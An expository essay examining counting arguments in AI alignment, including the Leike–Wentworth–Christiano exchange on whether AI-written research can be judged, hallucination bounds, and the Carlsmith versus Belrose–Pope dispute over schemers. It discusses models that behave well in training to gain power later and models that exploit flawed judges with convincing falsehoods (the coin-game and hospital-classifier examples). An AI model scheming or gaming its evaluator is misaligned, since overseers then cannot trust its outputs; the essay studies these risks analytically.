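# Counting arguments about convincing falsehoods among possible AI outputs

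## The argument and the exchange in which it was made

A counting argument infers what a process will probably produce from how many possible results there are of each kind. This one concerns AI systems whose work is checked by someone of limited ability. Among a system's possible outputs, those that merely look correct to the checker far outnumber those that are correct. So, the reasoning goes, a system built to win the checker's approval will mostly produce convincing errors. The argument comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. It matters there because many plans for handling advanced AI depend on people approving work they could not have done themselves.

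A multiplication problem can illustrate the terms. A pupil has to multiply 4,812 by 739, and the teacher checks only that the answer has seven digits and ends in 8. The teacher is the *judge*, which is whatever accepts, rejects or scores an output. A judge can be a person, a test suite, a trained model or a procedure that combines them. The 900,000 numbers that would pass this check form the *accepted set*. One of them, 3,556,068, is the right answer. Each of the other 899,999 is a *convincing falsehood*, an incorrect output that the judge accepts, whether or not the pupil meant to deceive anybody.

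### A plan to let AI systems do the research

In March 2022 Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, proposed on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, that people could build an AI system just capable and well-behaved enough to speed up alignment research, then use its findings to align stronger systems. The title of the post, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, comes from the software term for the simplest version of a product that is already useful. One reason for the proposal was that humans can solve only a small part of all problems, and Leike thought a complete solution to alignment might lie outside that part. He also thought there were too few researchers to pursue all their ideas, and that a machine that did research would let money and computing power make up for the shortage.

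The plan relies on the idea that "evaluation is often easier than generation". Leike found it much easier to judge whether an alignment idea was promising than to come up with a good one, just as checking a finished sudoku is faster than solving it. A model might then write a hundred ideas, or a million, and people would keep the best. If people can recognize a good proposal, perhaps with help from AI systems they trust, then existing methods might be enough to train the research system, especially reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs. Leike added that if people cannot tell good proposals from bad ones even with help, then good proposals by human authors will not be adopted either.

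John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thought the plan went wrong in keeping the best of a million ideas, which amounts to halving the pile about twenty times. After the post reached the forum LessWrong, he objected in the comments that optimizing for strategies that look promising to a human reviewer also rewards strategies that fool the reviewer. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the general rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Wentworth argued that where this is the main difficulty, evaluation is no easier than generation.

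Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, thought the size of the problem depended on the field. He said that in mathematics, physics and computer science, recognizing good work is far easier than producing it, even without formal statements to check. In other fields, everything depends on complicated judgments, and the gap between recognizing and producing good work is small. He put alignment somewhere in the middle. Wentworth replied that the fields where recognition is easy all have robust mathematical formulations of the things they study, and that alignment has none yet. Christiano did not accept this as an explanation, because robust formulations are also easier to recognize than to find. He said recognition can take effort and still be easier than generation.

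### The count

Christiano then tried to clarify the worry by suggesting two possibilities. Compared with humans, AI systems might be much better at persuasion than at alignment research, or even a human author might find it easier to trick readers than to write a good proposal. Wentworth replied with the counting argument.

Wentworth considered all possible ten-page documents that some human evaluator would judge to be good alignment proposals, and asked what fraction of them are actually good. Being good, as well as looking good, is an additional complicated constraint. His heuristic was that in a high-dimensional space (one where an object can vary in very many ways at once), any constraint that is not simple shrinks the set exponentially. By this reasoning, the good proposals are exponentially fewer than the good-looking ones. He allowed the evaluator some assistance but thought it made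 little difference to the argument.

The exponent might come from the number of separate points a proposal has to get right. Suppose there are a hundred, the evaluator can check none of them, and a document picked at random is as likely to be wrong as right on each. Then one good-looking document in 2^100 is right on all of them.

Another commenter under *A minimal viable product for alignment* put numbers on the nested sets. They are illustrative, and nobody measured them.

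| Set | Size | Share of the set above |
|---|---|---|
| All strings of 10,000 bits | 2^10000 | |
| Coherent English text | 2^1000 | 1 in 2^9000 |
| Alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer | 2^200 | 1 in 2^800 |
| Proposals that are correct and would result in aligned AI | 2^100 | 1 in 2^100 |

Ten thousand bits hold only about 1,250 characters of plain text, so these documents are closer in length to a long paragraph than to ten pages, but this doesn't affect the argument. The reviewer in the example rejects all but one in 2^800 of the coherent texts, yet only one in 2^100 of the proposals he accepts is correct, or roughly one in 10^30.

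The commenter expressed the consequence in bits of selection. Each bit halves the set of remaining outputs, so ten bits cut it about a thousandfold. A system that picks at random among promising-looking strings is a hundred bits short. Selecting further for appearance cannot supply the missing bits, because every remaining string already looks promising to this reviewer. They have to come from something that tracks the truth, which the commenter thought people could plausibly find. The commenter also granted that a reviewer with more time would accept fewer falsehoods, but did not think this would make the plan work.

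### The argument in steps

Laid out with its missing parts filled in, the argument runs as follows.

1. The judge accepts some set of the possible outputs.
2. An accepted output may still be incorrect, and correctness is a further complicated constraint on the accepted set.
3. In a high-dimensional space, each further complicated constraint shrinks a set exponentially.
4. So convincing falsehoods vastly outnumber correct outputs in the accepted set. (From 1, 2 and 3.)
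5. A process that optimizes for the judge's approval lands in the accepted set, and lands on each kind of output there roughly in proportion to how many there are of that kind.
6. So a process that optimizes for the judge's approval will almost always produce a convincing falsehood. (From 4 and 5.)

Wentworth's comment goes only as far as step 4. He offered the ratio of the two numbers as the relevant meaning of "easier" in the claim that it is easier to trick people than to write a good proposal. Step 5 moves from "there are more" to "optimization will land there", and that does not follow from any count. A pupil who writes down any seven-digit number ending in 8 gets the product right once in 900,000 tries, while one who multiplies gets it right nearly every time, even though the accepted set is the same for both. The commenter with the powers of two made the same point about alignment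 research. Truth-seeking humans who do it reach only a tiny part of the 2^200 persuasive ideas, and most of that part lies among the 2^100 true ones. Even with a ratio of one in 10^30, the outcome depends on how the search moves through the space.

Premise 3 also needs a qualification. An added constraint shrinks a set only to the extent that earlier constraints do not already imply it. If the teacher also casts out nines, a check that compares remainders after division by nine, the accepted set falls from 900,000 to 100,000 and still includes the right answer. If the teacher redoes the whole multiplication, the set falls to one, and requiring correctness as well as acceptance excludes nothing more. How much premise 2 contributes to the argument therefore depends on the judge, and the argument as Wentworth stated it almost entirely omits the judge's quality.

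### An older relative

In a 2014 essay, Stuart Armstrong described a similar danger for people who search through possible futures and choose the one that looks best. He used the term "siren world" for a future that somebody has designed to look attractive while hiding something terrible. A "marketing world" has no such designer, but it ranks highest in the search because it seems good rather than because it is good.

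The resemblance is close, but in Armstrong's setting the deceptive worlds are much *rarer* than the acceptable ones. In one illustration from the discussion under the essay, an acceptable world occurs once in 10^100 and a siren or marketing world once in 10^120. Someone who looks at 10^101 or 10^102 random worlds will very probably find an acceptable one and no deceptive one. Someone who looks at far more than 10^120 will find a deceptive one and choose it, because it ranks above everything else on the list. Because the choice depends on ranking, a few convincing falsehoods are enough if the search is large and they score best, so a version of the conclusion can hold even where step 4 is false.

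The claim that hard selection does harm needs its own premise, which a critic in that discussion repeatedly asked for. Suppose that, among the worlds that pass a first check, looking even better has no correlation with being good. Then the best-looking world should be on average about as good as a random one from the same group, and hard selection does no harm. For it to do harm, the best-looking worlds must tend to be worse than the rest of the group. Another participant thought they would be, because real improvements become hard to find as a world gets closer to ideal, while exploiting a human bias stays about as easy. This intuition about judges is plausible, but neither the essay nor the comments tested it.

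### The replies

Christiano made three objections to the counting argument in the thread under *A minimal viable product for alignment*. His first was that it applies to a human author just as well as to a model. If the argument worked, almost everything humans wrote to look like good alignment work would be persuasive but bad, which he called "kind of true and kind of not true". He thought people would make better estimates by imagining that they had delegated the work to sociopathic humans, or to humans with somewhat different strengths.

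This objection seriously weakens the argument as a count. Human research has many faults, but nobody believes that only one in 10^30 convincing papers is sound. If humans do so much better than the ratio, something else determines what they write.

Wentworth replied that people who write their own proposals can introspect on the process that generates them, so they can trust the process and not just the output, and they get "a ton of bits from that". Authors who make their thinking legible can pass some of this information on to readers who know what to look for, because humans find it harder to fake a whole train of thought than a conclusion. Wentworth expected AI systems to think so differently from us that they would probably find it easier to fake a human-legible train of thought than to follow one.

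That may be right, but it is a claim about how AI systems reason, and the number of possible ten-page documents doesn't support it. Wentworth's case at this point depends on the source of the outputs, which was already the weak point in step 5.

The second objection was that the count did not depend on how smart the human judge was. Christiano took this as a sign that the argument had become disconnected from what matters. Wentworth replied that he did not think the human's intelligence was a key consideration. Christiano answered that how well people can evaluate claims about alignment surely determines whether delegating the work is easier than doing it. He thought a heuristic was obviously wrong if it implied that evaluation is never easier than generation until the evaluator is nearly perfect. Wentworth agreed that this was the crux of their disagreement, and the exchange ended there.

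Third, Christiano distinguished short evaluations from long ones. When the judge has little time, fooling him is obviously easier than doing good work. When the evaluation is long and similarly informed critics are pointing out holes, Christiano thought it "rapidly becomes easier to just do good work". He thought how rapidly would depend on the kind of work, but gave no figures.

Leike also replied in the thread. He strongly agreed that people would eventually find it very difficult to tell good AI-written proposals from ones that only look good. He then separated two claims that people often conflate when they say "evaluation is easier". The strong claim is that humans can tell all good proposals from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. It matters far more to avoid accepting bad proposals than to avoid missing good ones, because a model can always write more. If the strong claim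 were true, RLHF should be enough for the first research systems, but Leike thought it was unlikely to be true. He was generally optimistic about the weaker claim, that AI-assisted humans are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them.

But the weaker claim does not rebut the counting argument. A judge can find evaluation much easier than generation and still accept a set of outputs full of errors, as the hurried teacher does.

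Some of the other participants worried less about AI systems than about readers. One thought that people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws, the reverse of Leike's fear that good proposals would go unadopted, and cited the history of philosophy and cryptography as evidence. Christiano replied that people often make mistakes but still find it easier to recognize good ciphers, and attacks on them, than to invent either. The commenter responded with the example of AES, a widely used encryption standard, guessing that designing it took perhaps a tenth of the effort that had gone into learning what a good cipher must withstand, and adding that even now nobody can prove it secure.

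One participant noted that human proposals contain honest mistakes, but nobody has selected them for looking secure while being insecure, so our experience of reviewing them may lead us to overestimate how well we catch errors. Another said the problem arises only if developers train a model against human evaluations of its research. A model that imitates existing alignment research would be no more likely to fool its readers than that research is, and it might still speed up the work considerably. If this is right, premise 5 is false for imitation, and the argument applies only to selection for approval.

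### The same disagreement two years later

Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, traced most of his differences with Christiano to whether people can easily verify solutions to problems. This time he argued from the things in his house, such as his keyboard, desk, chair and refrigerator, rather than counting documents. If he picked one at random and researched it deeply, he wrote, he would usually find it was bad in ways that he had not noticed but that made his life worse. Manufacturers gain nothing by fixing faults that buyers do not notice. He expected research that people outsource to AI systems to go bad in the same way, though he thought there was a significant probability that such outsourcing would succeed.

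The household version gives a reason for premise 5 that the count lacked. Effort goes into the qualities the judge can see, and the rest are left to chance. This version is weak evidence, because it consists of one person's judgments of his own furniture. One commenter reported the opposite experience, that learning more about popular products mostly turned up clever features he had missed. Another pointed out that people can tell whether a chair holds them up without being able to build one. Wentworth answered that people can't easily verify all the properties that matter to them, and gave the example of a sore neck that starts hours after sitting down at a badly placed screen. He considered his view very testable, but thought testing it would take deep research into many different things.

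Another commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* divided hard-to-verify work into two kinds. In the first, the reviewer knows he cannot follow the work and can reject it or ask for an explanation. In the second, he is sure the work is right but has overlooked a problem. Only the second kind leads him to accept convincing falsehoods. Based on experience with code review, the commenter guessed that such cases are rare when the reviewer is good, though some bugs still get through.

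## From a count to a probability

Wentworth's ratio compares two numbers of documents. Anyone deciding whether to rely on an accepted document needs a probability instead, and to get one they must also know how likely each document is to turn up. The *base distribution* supplies this. It is the probability a model gives each output before any selection by the judge. Adding up the probabilities of all the outputs in a set gives the set's probability mass. If the judge takes the first output that passes, then

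> chance that an accepted output is correct = mass of the correct accepted outputs ÷ mass of all accepted outputs

If every output is equally likely, the individual probabilities cancel, and the chance that a promising proposal is correct is the number of correct promising proposals divided by the number of promising ones. With 2^100 correct proposals among 2^200 promising ones, that chance is 2^-100. A different base distribution can give a different chance from the same counts. If a model is 2^100 times as likely to produce each correct proposal as each incorrect one, its promising proposals are correct about half the time.

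### An example small enough to count

A function that turns three input bits into one output bit has a truth table with eight rows, one for each possible input. Each row holds a 0 or a 1, so there are 2^8 = 256 such functions, and only one of them is the correct answer. A judge tests five rows and rejects any function that gets any of them wrong. The other three rows can hold anything, so the judge accepts 2^3 = 8 functions, of which one is correct and seven are convincing falsehoods. If all 256 functions are equally likely, the probability that an accepted function is correct is 1/8.

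With ten input bits the table has 1,024 rows. If a judge tests 1,000 of them, nearly 98 per cent, 2^24 (16,777,216) functions still pass, and only one of those is correct. Wentworth's conclusion therefore holds here even for a very thorough judge, as long as the functions are equally likely. But a typical accepted function is wrong on only about 12 of the 24 untested rows, so it is right on almost 99 per cent of the table. Whether that is good enough depends on what the rows are for, which is left out when functions are counted only as correct or incorrect.

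Each test halves the number of remaining functions, because in an arbitrary table you can't infer anything about one row from the others. For independent constraints like these, the rule that the set shrinks exponentially as constraints are added is exactly true.

Now suppose people know that the function they want is a parity rule. Such a rule reports whether the number of 1s among some of the input bits is odd, and perhaps flips the result. For three input bits there are 16 parity rules, and any two of them agree on at most half the rows, so testing any five rows rules out all but the right one. For ten input bits there are 2,048 rules, and testing any 513 rows is enough. The judge who tests 1,000 rows therefore faces no convincing falsehoods if the function must be a parity rule, compared with 16,777,215 if it could be any table.

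Most cases lie between these two, with looking right and being right somewhat correlated. The earlier figure of one in 2^100, for a proposal that has to get a hundred points right, holds only if each point has an even chance of being right, independently of the others. If each point still has an even chance but all hundred depend on one insight, so that either all are right or all are wrong, half of the good-looking proposals are right on everything. If the points are independent but each has a 99 per cent chance of being right in a good-looking proposal, 37 per cent of such proposals are right on everything. Neither Wentworth nor his critics estimated how strong the correlation is for alignment proposals.

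### What counts as one output

The answer also depends on how the outputs are written down. A truth table describes each function once, but a programmer can write the same function in many ways. Suppose the judge receives programs of exactly 10,000 bits, in a language that ignores everything after an end marker. If the right function needs 100 bits, the other 9,900 can hold anything, so 2^9900 of the programs compute it. Suppose each wrong function that passes the 1,000 tests needs 24 more bits to specify what it does on the untested rows. Then 2^9876 programs compute each of these functions. There are almost 2^24 such functions, so about 2^9900 of the accepted programs are wrong. Roughly half of the accepted programs are therefore correct, although the accepted functions are the same 16,777,216 as before.

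Padding can favour a wrong rule over the right one. If a wrong rule that passes the tests needs only 90 bits, it has about a thousand times as many programs as the right one. Counting ten-page documents raises the same problem, because a proposal that can be worded in a million ways is counted a million times. Raising the limit to eleven pages would add good and bad proposals that did not fit before, in unknown proportions. Wentworth could just as well have counted ideas or arguments, and "equally likely" would have meant something different in each case.

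The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the classic example of this difficulty in 1889. He imagined an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and a chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) drawn at random. He asked how likely the chord is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

- Pick both ends at random on the circle. With one end at a corner of the triangle, the chord is longer than a side only if the other end falls on the third of the circle between the opposite corners, so the answer is 1/3.
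- Pick a radius, then a random point on it, and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies in the half of the radius nearer the centre, so the answer is 1/2.
- Pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The chord is longer than a side if the midpoint falls inside a circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

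The answers differ because each method makes something different equally likely, and so spreads the probability differently over the same chords. The question has no single answer until someone specifies how to draw the chord.

A defender of the counting argument can reply that correct proposals would be a tiny share under almost any description that doesn't already build in knowledge of the right answer. This is a fair reason for pessimism if you know nothing about where the outputs come from. But "almost any description" relies on counting descriptions, which has the same problem as counting outputs. Developers also know a good deal about where a model's outputs come from, since they chose its training data.

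### Odds before and after the judge

A different form of the probability separates the source of the outputs from the judge. The odds that an output is correct are the chance that it is correct divided by the chance that it is not. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, builds a theory of reliable problem-solving from unreliable parts on one consequence of Bayes' rule:

> odds after acceptance = odds before acceptance × the judge's likelihood ratio

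The likelihood ratio is the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts divided by the false acceptance rate, which is the share of incorrect outputs that the judge accepts. The rule follows from the definition of probability above. The mass of accepted correct outputs is the share of outputs that are correct times the rate at which the judge accepts them. The mass of convincing falsehoods is the share of outputs that are incorrect times the false acceptance rate. Dividing the first mass by the second gives the rule.

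Suppose a model writes 100,000 outputs and 0.1 per cent of them, or 100, are correct. The judge accepts all 100, along with 5 per cent of the 99,900 incorrect ones, which is 4,995. So 100 of the 5,095 accepted outputs are correct, about 2 per cent. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20, and the odds have risen from 1 to 999 to 20 to 999. The same judge gives very different results with better sources:

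| Correct before the judge | Correct among accepted outputs |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 50% | 95% |

Whether a 5 per cent false acceptance rate is good enough therefore depends on what the judge is checking. If only one output in a thousand is correct, the rate must fall below about 0.1 per cent before an accepted output is more likely right than wrong, and to about one in 100,000 before 99 per cent of accepted outputs are correct. A judge with a ratio of 1 accepts true and false outputs at the same rate, so his acceptance gives no information. If polish impresses a reader so much that he accepts a larger share of false outputs than of true ones, the ratio is below 1 and his acceptance lowers the probability that an output is correct.

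The same formula applies to the truth tables. Among all 2^1024 functions on ten bits, the judge who tests 1,000 rows accepts only about one incorrect function in 2^1000. That likelihood ratio is far higher than any real reviewer's, but the prior odds of a correct function are about one in 2^1024, so the odds after acceptance are still only about one in 2^24. Nearly all of the functions this judge rejects are random tables that no programmer would submit. For a real source, the formula should use the false acceptance rate among the errors that source makes, and these are probably harder to spot than random ones.

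Aksu's lemma assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent of how the generator produced an output, given whether the output is correct. This is reasonable when the judge doesn't influence what the model writes. Training a model on the judge's approval undermines the assumption, because it can shift the model towards errors that this judge misses. Bayes' rule still holds, but applying it requires measuring the false acceptance rate again on the new outputs.

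### Judges that accept nothing false

If the false acceptance rate is zero, there are no convincing falsehoods. Every accepted output is correct, no matter how many incorrect outputs exist or how the model weights them. Proof checkers come closest to this. They are programs that accept a mathematical proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps. Aksu lists them among the judges with a high likelihood ratio. As long as the program has no bugs, the axioms are true and the rules lead from true statements only to true ones, a proof checker accepts no false theorem, however persuasive the text around the proof is.

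Such a judge cannot make a poor source produce correct attempts more often. If one attempt in a thousand is correct, a thousand independent attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and it takes about 4,600 to reach 99 per cent. A source that wrote down random truth tables would in practice never succeed. People can see this kind of failure because they have no proof, but nothing alerts them when they accept a convincing falsehood.

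The guarantee also covers only the formal statement given to the checker. Suppose a programmer wants a sorting program and specifies that the output must be a list in ascending order, but forgets to require that it contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof checker will correctly accept a proof that it does. A commenter under *A minimal viable product for alignment* wrote that formalizing an alignment argument is very difficult and does not help much, because people still rely on informal arguments that the formal concepts match the ones they care about. Christiano replied that it is easier to recognize a good argument that a formalism is inadequate than to come up with one.

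Both points seem right to me only if they are about different questions, so it helps to treat the checker and the person who approves the statement as one judge.

The combined judge accepts a falsehood whenever the person approves a statement that doesn't capture what people wanted. The checker still reduces the person's work, because a statement is usually much shorter than its proof and the same statement can be used for many attempted proofs.

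### A bound on hallucination

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about language models that uses counts of plausible errors. A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model produces. The paper studies base models, which have learned to reproduce the distribution of a body of text but have had no further training on ratings or rewards. No judge selects the outputs, but the theorem considers only plausible strings, which correspond to the accepted set, and divides them into valid strings and errors.

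The proof turns the model into a classifier. Imagine a test in which half the items come from the training text, which by assumption contains no errors, and half are errors drawn uniformly at random. Let V be the number of valid strings and E the number of errors. The classifier calls a string valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. The theorem then states that

> model's error rate ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − V/E − δ

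Here δ measures miscalibration, the difference between the probability the model gives to all strings above the threshold and the probability the training distribution gives them. When the model answers questions, V becomes the largest number of valid responses to any question and E the smallest number of erroneous ones.

The classifier can make two kinds of mistake, and each forces the model to produce errors. An error above the threshold makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model produces it with probability greater than 1/E, more than twice as much. The classifier also wrongly rejects valid strings below the threshold. A calibrated model puts as much probability below the threshold as the training text does. The valid strings there can account for at most V/E of it, since each gets 1/E or less, and the rest must be on errors.

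Birthdays show the size of the terms. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is about half a percentage point. Dates of birth follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has never seen. For arbitrary facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues proved that with at least 99 per cent probability

> error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

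where N is the number of training examples and s is the share of them whose question appears with an answer exactly once. The reason for using s is a result that goes back to Alan Turing: the share of a sample that occurs only once estimates how much probability belongs to things the sample has missed. If s is 20 per cent and N is a billion, a perfectly calibrated model must be wrong at least about 19 per cent of the time. With a million examples, the guarantee falls to about 8 per cent. The bound is close to the best possible for large samples. A model that memorizes every birthday it has seen, abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise guesses a random date has an error rate of roughly s.

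If each birthday had 2^100 wrong answers instead of 364, the guaranteed error rate would rise by only half a percentage point. With so many falsehoods, a guess is almost never right. How often the model has to guess depends on what it could learn from its training text, not on the number of falsehoods.

Errors can have causes other than ignorance. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten independent trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D. The set of possible wrong answers was the same for both models, and the researchers attribute the difference mainly to V3 being a poor model for the task.

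The assumptions limit where the result applies. Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors. They expect errors in real text to raise the error rate, so this assumption makes the bound conservative. They also assume that each fact can be written in only one way, and expect more hallucinations when that isn't true. The birthday bound requires facts to be random and independent of one another. Mathematics and alignment research don't meet this requirement, because a person who understands one result can often derive others.

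The birthday bound extends Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not include questions or abstaining. One error term in that work grows with the size of the training corpus. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the older bound gives no information for a large enough corpus unless one also assumes that the probabilities of the facts are regular enough.

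Calibration matters most, and Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining produces it, because whenever δ is not zero, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would reduce the loss that training minimizes. This fits OpenAI's published measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. A system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as a model of text. The bound therefore does not make errors inevitable in finished products. Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, adds that developers can change what reaches the user by retrieving evidence, rejecting candidates or having people review them.

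Later training often still rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". Under that scoring, a blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining earns nothing. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. If t is 50 per cent, a mistake loses one point, so a blind guess at a birthday loses almost a point on average and the model scores higher by abstaining.

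## Whether search reaches the outputs that a count describes

Step 5 of the counting argument depends on the assumption that a search for approval is equally likely to find any output in the accepted set. The longest dispute about this kind of assumption is about the goals of neural networks, but part of it also applies to documents.

### Networks that should have overfitted

In a 2023 report, the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith asked how likely training is to produce a *schemer*, a model that behaves well in training only to gain power later. One of his arguments was based on counting possible goals. Behaving well in training is a useful first step towards almost any long-term goal, so a schemer can have almost any such goal and still earn a high reward. A model that earns the reward for other reasons needs fairly specific goals. In this sense there are "more" schemers, so we should expect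 training to select one, other things equal.

In their 2024 essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied with a parody of the counting argument. A network *overfits* when it gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. Overfitted networks can do almost anything on new inputs, while a network that generalizes has to compute something specific, so by the same counting, training should nearly always produce overfitting.

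Their example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, and the training data covers 992 of the pairs. Roughly 10^430,096,561 functions get all 992 right. The share of these that also gets more than half of the other pairs right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Networks still generalize on this task. Wider networks can represent more functions, most of them bad, but they usually generalize better than narrow ones.

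Tom Goldstein and colleagues found some of the bad networks by adding a term to the training objective that rewards failure on held-out examples. In an experiment that Belrose and Pope describe, ordinary training produced a network that was right on 98.5 per cent of new examples. Many other networks close to the path that training took fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53 per cent on new examples, where guessing gives 50. Ordinary training avoided the bad networks, although the count of them was accurate.

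Belrose and Pope blamed the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when nothing is known to favour any of them. The same principle gives three different answers to Bertrand's problem about a random chord of a circle. Without the principle, they saw very little reason to expect schemers, and they put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

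Carlsmith agreed that his argument was not rigorous, but he did not think the parody refuted it. Suppose all you know about Bob is that he ate out on Saturday in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Carlsmith would put a high probability on Chinese food. Then you learn that Bob went golfing last week, although the town has a thousand cinemas and only a hundred golf courses. Counting leisure venues would have misled you, but Carlsmith doubted that this should change your guess about the restaurant much. Likewise, somebody who knew nothing about how training works could reasonably have given overfitting a high probability and been wrong. He added that a count is for people who have no better evidence. Any evidence that training disfavours schemers can quickly outweigh the count, and he thought it more productive to examine such evidence than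 to argue about indifference.

This last concession matters more for outputs than for goals. Anyone can sample a model's answers to problems with known solutions and check how many are right, so there is often better evidence about outputs than a count of the possible ones.

One commenter defended the count differently. He had the impression that early attempts to train networks often failed, including by overfitting, and that people worked hard to find techniques to avoid this. If so, the absence of overfitting today doesn't show that anyone should have ruled it out beforehand. Even on this account, the outcome depended on the design of the training, not the number of bad networks. But the account makes the example less reassuring. Engineers could detect overfitting because they had held back examples whose answers they knew. A developer whose only check is a fallible judge can't detect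 convincing falsehoods this way, because the judge marks them as correct.

Other commenters argued that Belrose and Pope should have counted settings of a network's parameters instead of functions. A simple function corresponds to more settings than a complicated one does, much as a short program can be padded to a given length in more ways than a long one. Someone who counts settings should therefore expect networks to generalize. A critic asked what the counting added once simplicity determined the weights. For outputs it adds nothing, because a correctly weighted count is the probability mass of the base distribution.

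The dispute was about which network training selects and what goals it has, while Wentworth's argument is about which document a search selects. In both cases, a large number of bad possibilities doesn't by itself make a bad result likely. The optimistic evidence applies less well to Wentworth's argument, because the networks that learned to add had correct sums to learn from. A network that generalizes well from a fallible judge's scores learns the judge's standard, including its mistakes.

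In an example from the discussion under the essay, researchers trained a model to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The model learned to run right and ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed the problem, because those levels rewarded only the intended behaviour. A developer has no such training examples when the judge cannot tell the intended behaviour from the unintended one.

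### Theories nobody has thought of

Philosophers of science had a similar argument decades earlier. Scientists often accept whichever theory best explains the evidence. Bas van Fraassen objected in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) that they can only choose among theories somebody has thought of, so the one they choose may be "the best of a bad lot". He supported this with a count of the many theories, most of them never formulated, that fit the evidence so far at least as well as our best one. These theories conflict about everything beyond the evidence, so most of them must be false. If all we know about our best theory is that it belongs to this class, we have to treat it as a random member, which is probably false. The argument about AI outputs is nearly the same, with a judge in place of the evidence.

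Van Fraassen allows that scientists rank the available theories reliably, but denies that they have reason to expect a true one among them. In "Is the Best Good Enough?" (1993), Peter Lipton argued that these claims conflict. Scientists rank theories using background theories, for example about their instruments or about which causes are plausible, and the ranking could not be reliable if these were mostly false. But scientists chose the background theories by ranking earlier sets of candidates. If the ranking is reliable, at least some of those sets must have included a true theory, and scientists use the same background knowledge to think up new candidates.

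Lipton's reply depends on the judge ranking candidates reliably, so it doesn't help a judge who ranks convincing falsehoods first. It is more useful for explaining where good candidates come from. Much of the knowledge needed to judge proofs well is in the text that language models learn from, so where judges are competent, models have material for learning to produce good candidates. Researchers can measure how well models do this on solved problems, whereas nobody can sample theories that no one has formulated. Measurement is harder in alignment, which has few solved problems.

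### What selection does to the base distribution

Belrose and Pope also discuss selection among outputs. In their example, a hospital asks a language model for operation plans, has a classifier estimate how likely each one is to lead to a malpractice suit, and uses the plan with the lowest estimate. They argue that this system would not start scheming to prevent lawsuits, even with an enormous number of plans. They expect it to select plans that exploit the classifier, such as one where the staff keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. Such a plan is a convincing falsehood rather than a scheme, so the example supports Wentworth's worry and counts against Carlsmith's.

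How much selection it takes to get there depends on the base distribution and on the scores. Write p0(y) for the probability that the base distribution gives an output y, and r(y) for the judge's score. Reinforcement learning on language models typically looks for a new distribution q that makes this quantity as large as possible:

> average score under q − β × KL(q ‖ p0)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q(y)/p0(y)) over outputs drawn from q. It is zero when q equals p0 and grows as q moves away. The constant β is the price of moving, so a small β means strong selection pressure. The best possible distribution is

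> p*(y) = p0(y) × exp(r(y)/β) ÷ Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. The quantity to be maximized equals β log Z − β × KL(q ‖ p*). Its first term does not depend on q, and its second is zero only when q equals p*.

Dividing the formula for one output by the formula for another removes Z:

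> p*(y₁) ÷ p*(y₂) = [p0(y₁) ÷ p0(y₂)] × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

*GARDO* (2025), a paper about image generators, uses this ratio to explain how models come to exploit a flawed score. If two images are equally likely at the start and the score ranks the worse one higher, the trained model will produce the worse one more often. The ratio depends on the starting probabilities and the scores, not on the number of possible outputs.

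Suppose the judge only accepts or rejects, with a score of 1 or 0. Any two accepted outputs then have the same score, so the exponential is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the base distribution. As β falls, the model puts more of its probability on accepted outputs. In the limit, p* is the base distribution restricted to the accepted set, which Dymetman calls the filtered model.

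In the earlier example with one correct output in a thousand, the judge accepted 5 per cent of the model's outputs, and 2 per cent of those accepted were correct. After training at β = 0.1, the judge would accept 99.9 per cent of outputs, but still only 2 per cent of those accepted would be correct. Lowering β further would not change that 2 per cent.

With a graded judge the ratio can reverse. Suppose the base distribution and the scores are as follows:

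- Correct outputs have 20 per cent of the probability and score 0.9.
- Plain errors have 79.9 per cent and score 0.3.
- Convincing errors have 0.1 per cent and score 1.0.

The formula then gives:

| β | Correct | Plain errors | Convincing errors | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20% | 79.9% | 0.1% | 0.42 |
| 1 | 31% | 69% | 0.2% | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.90 |
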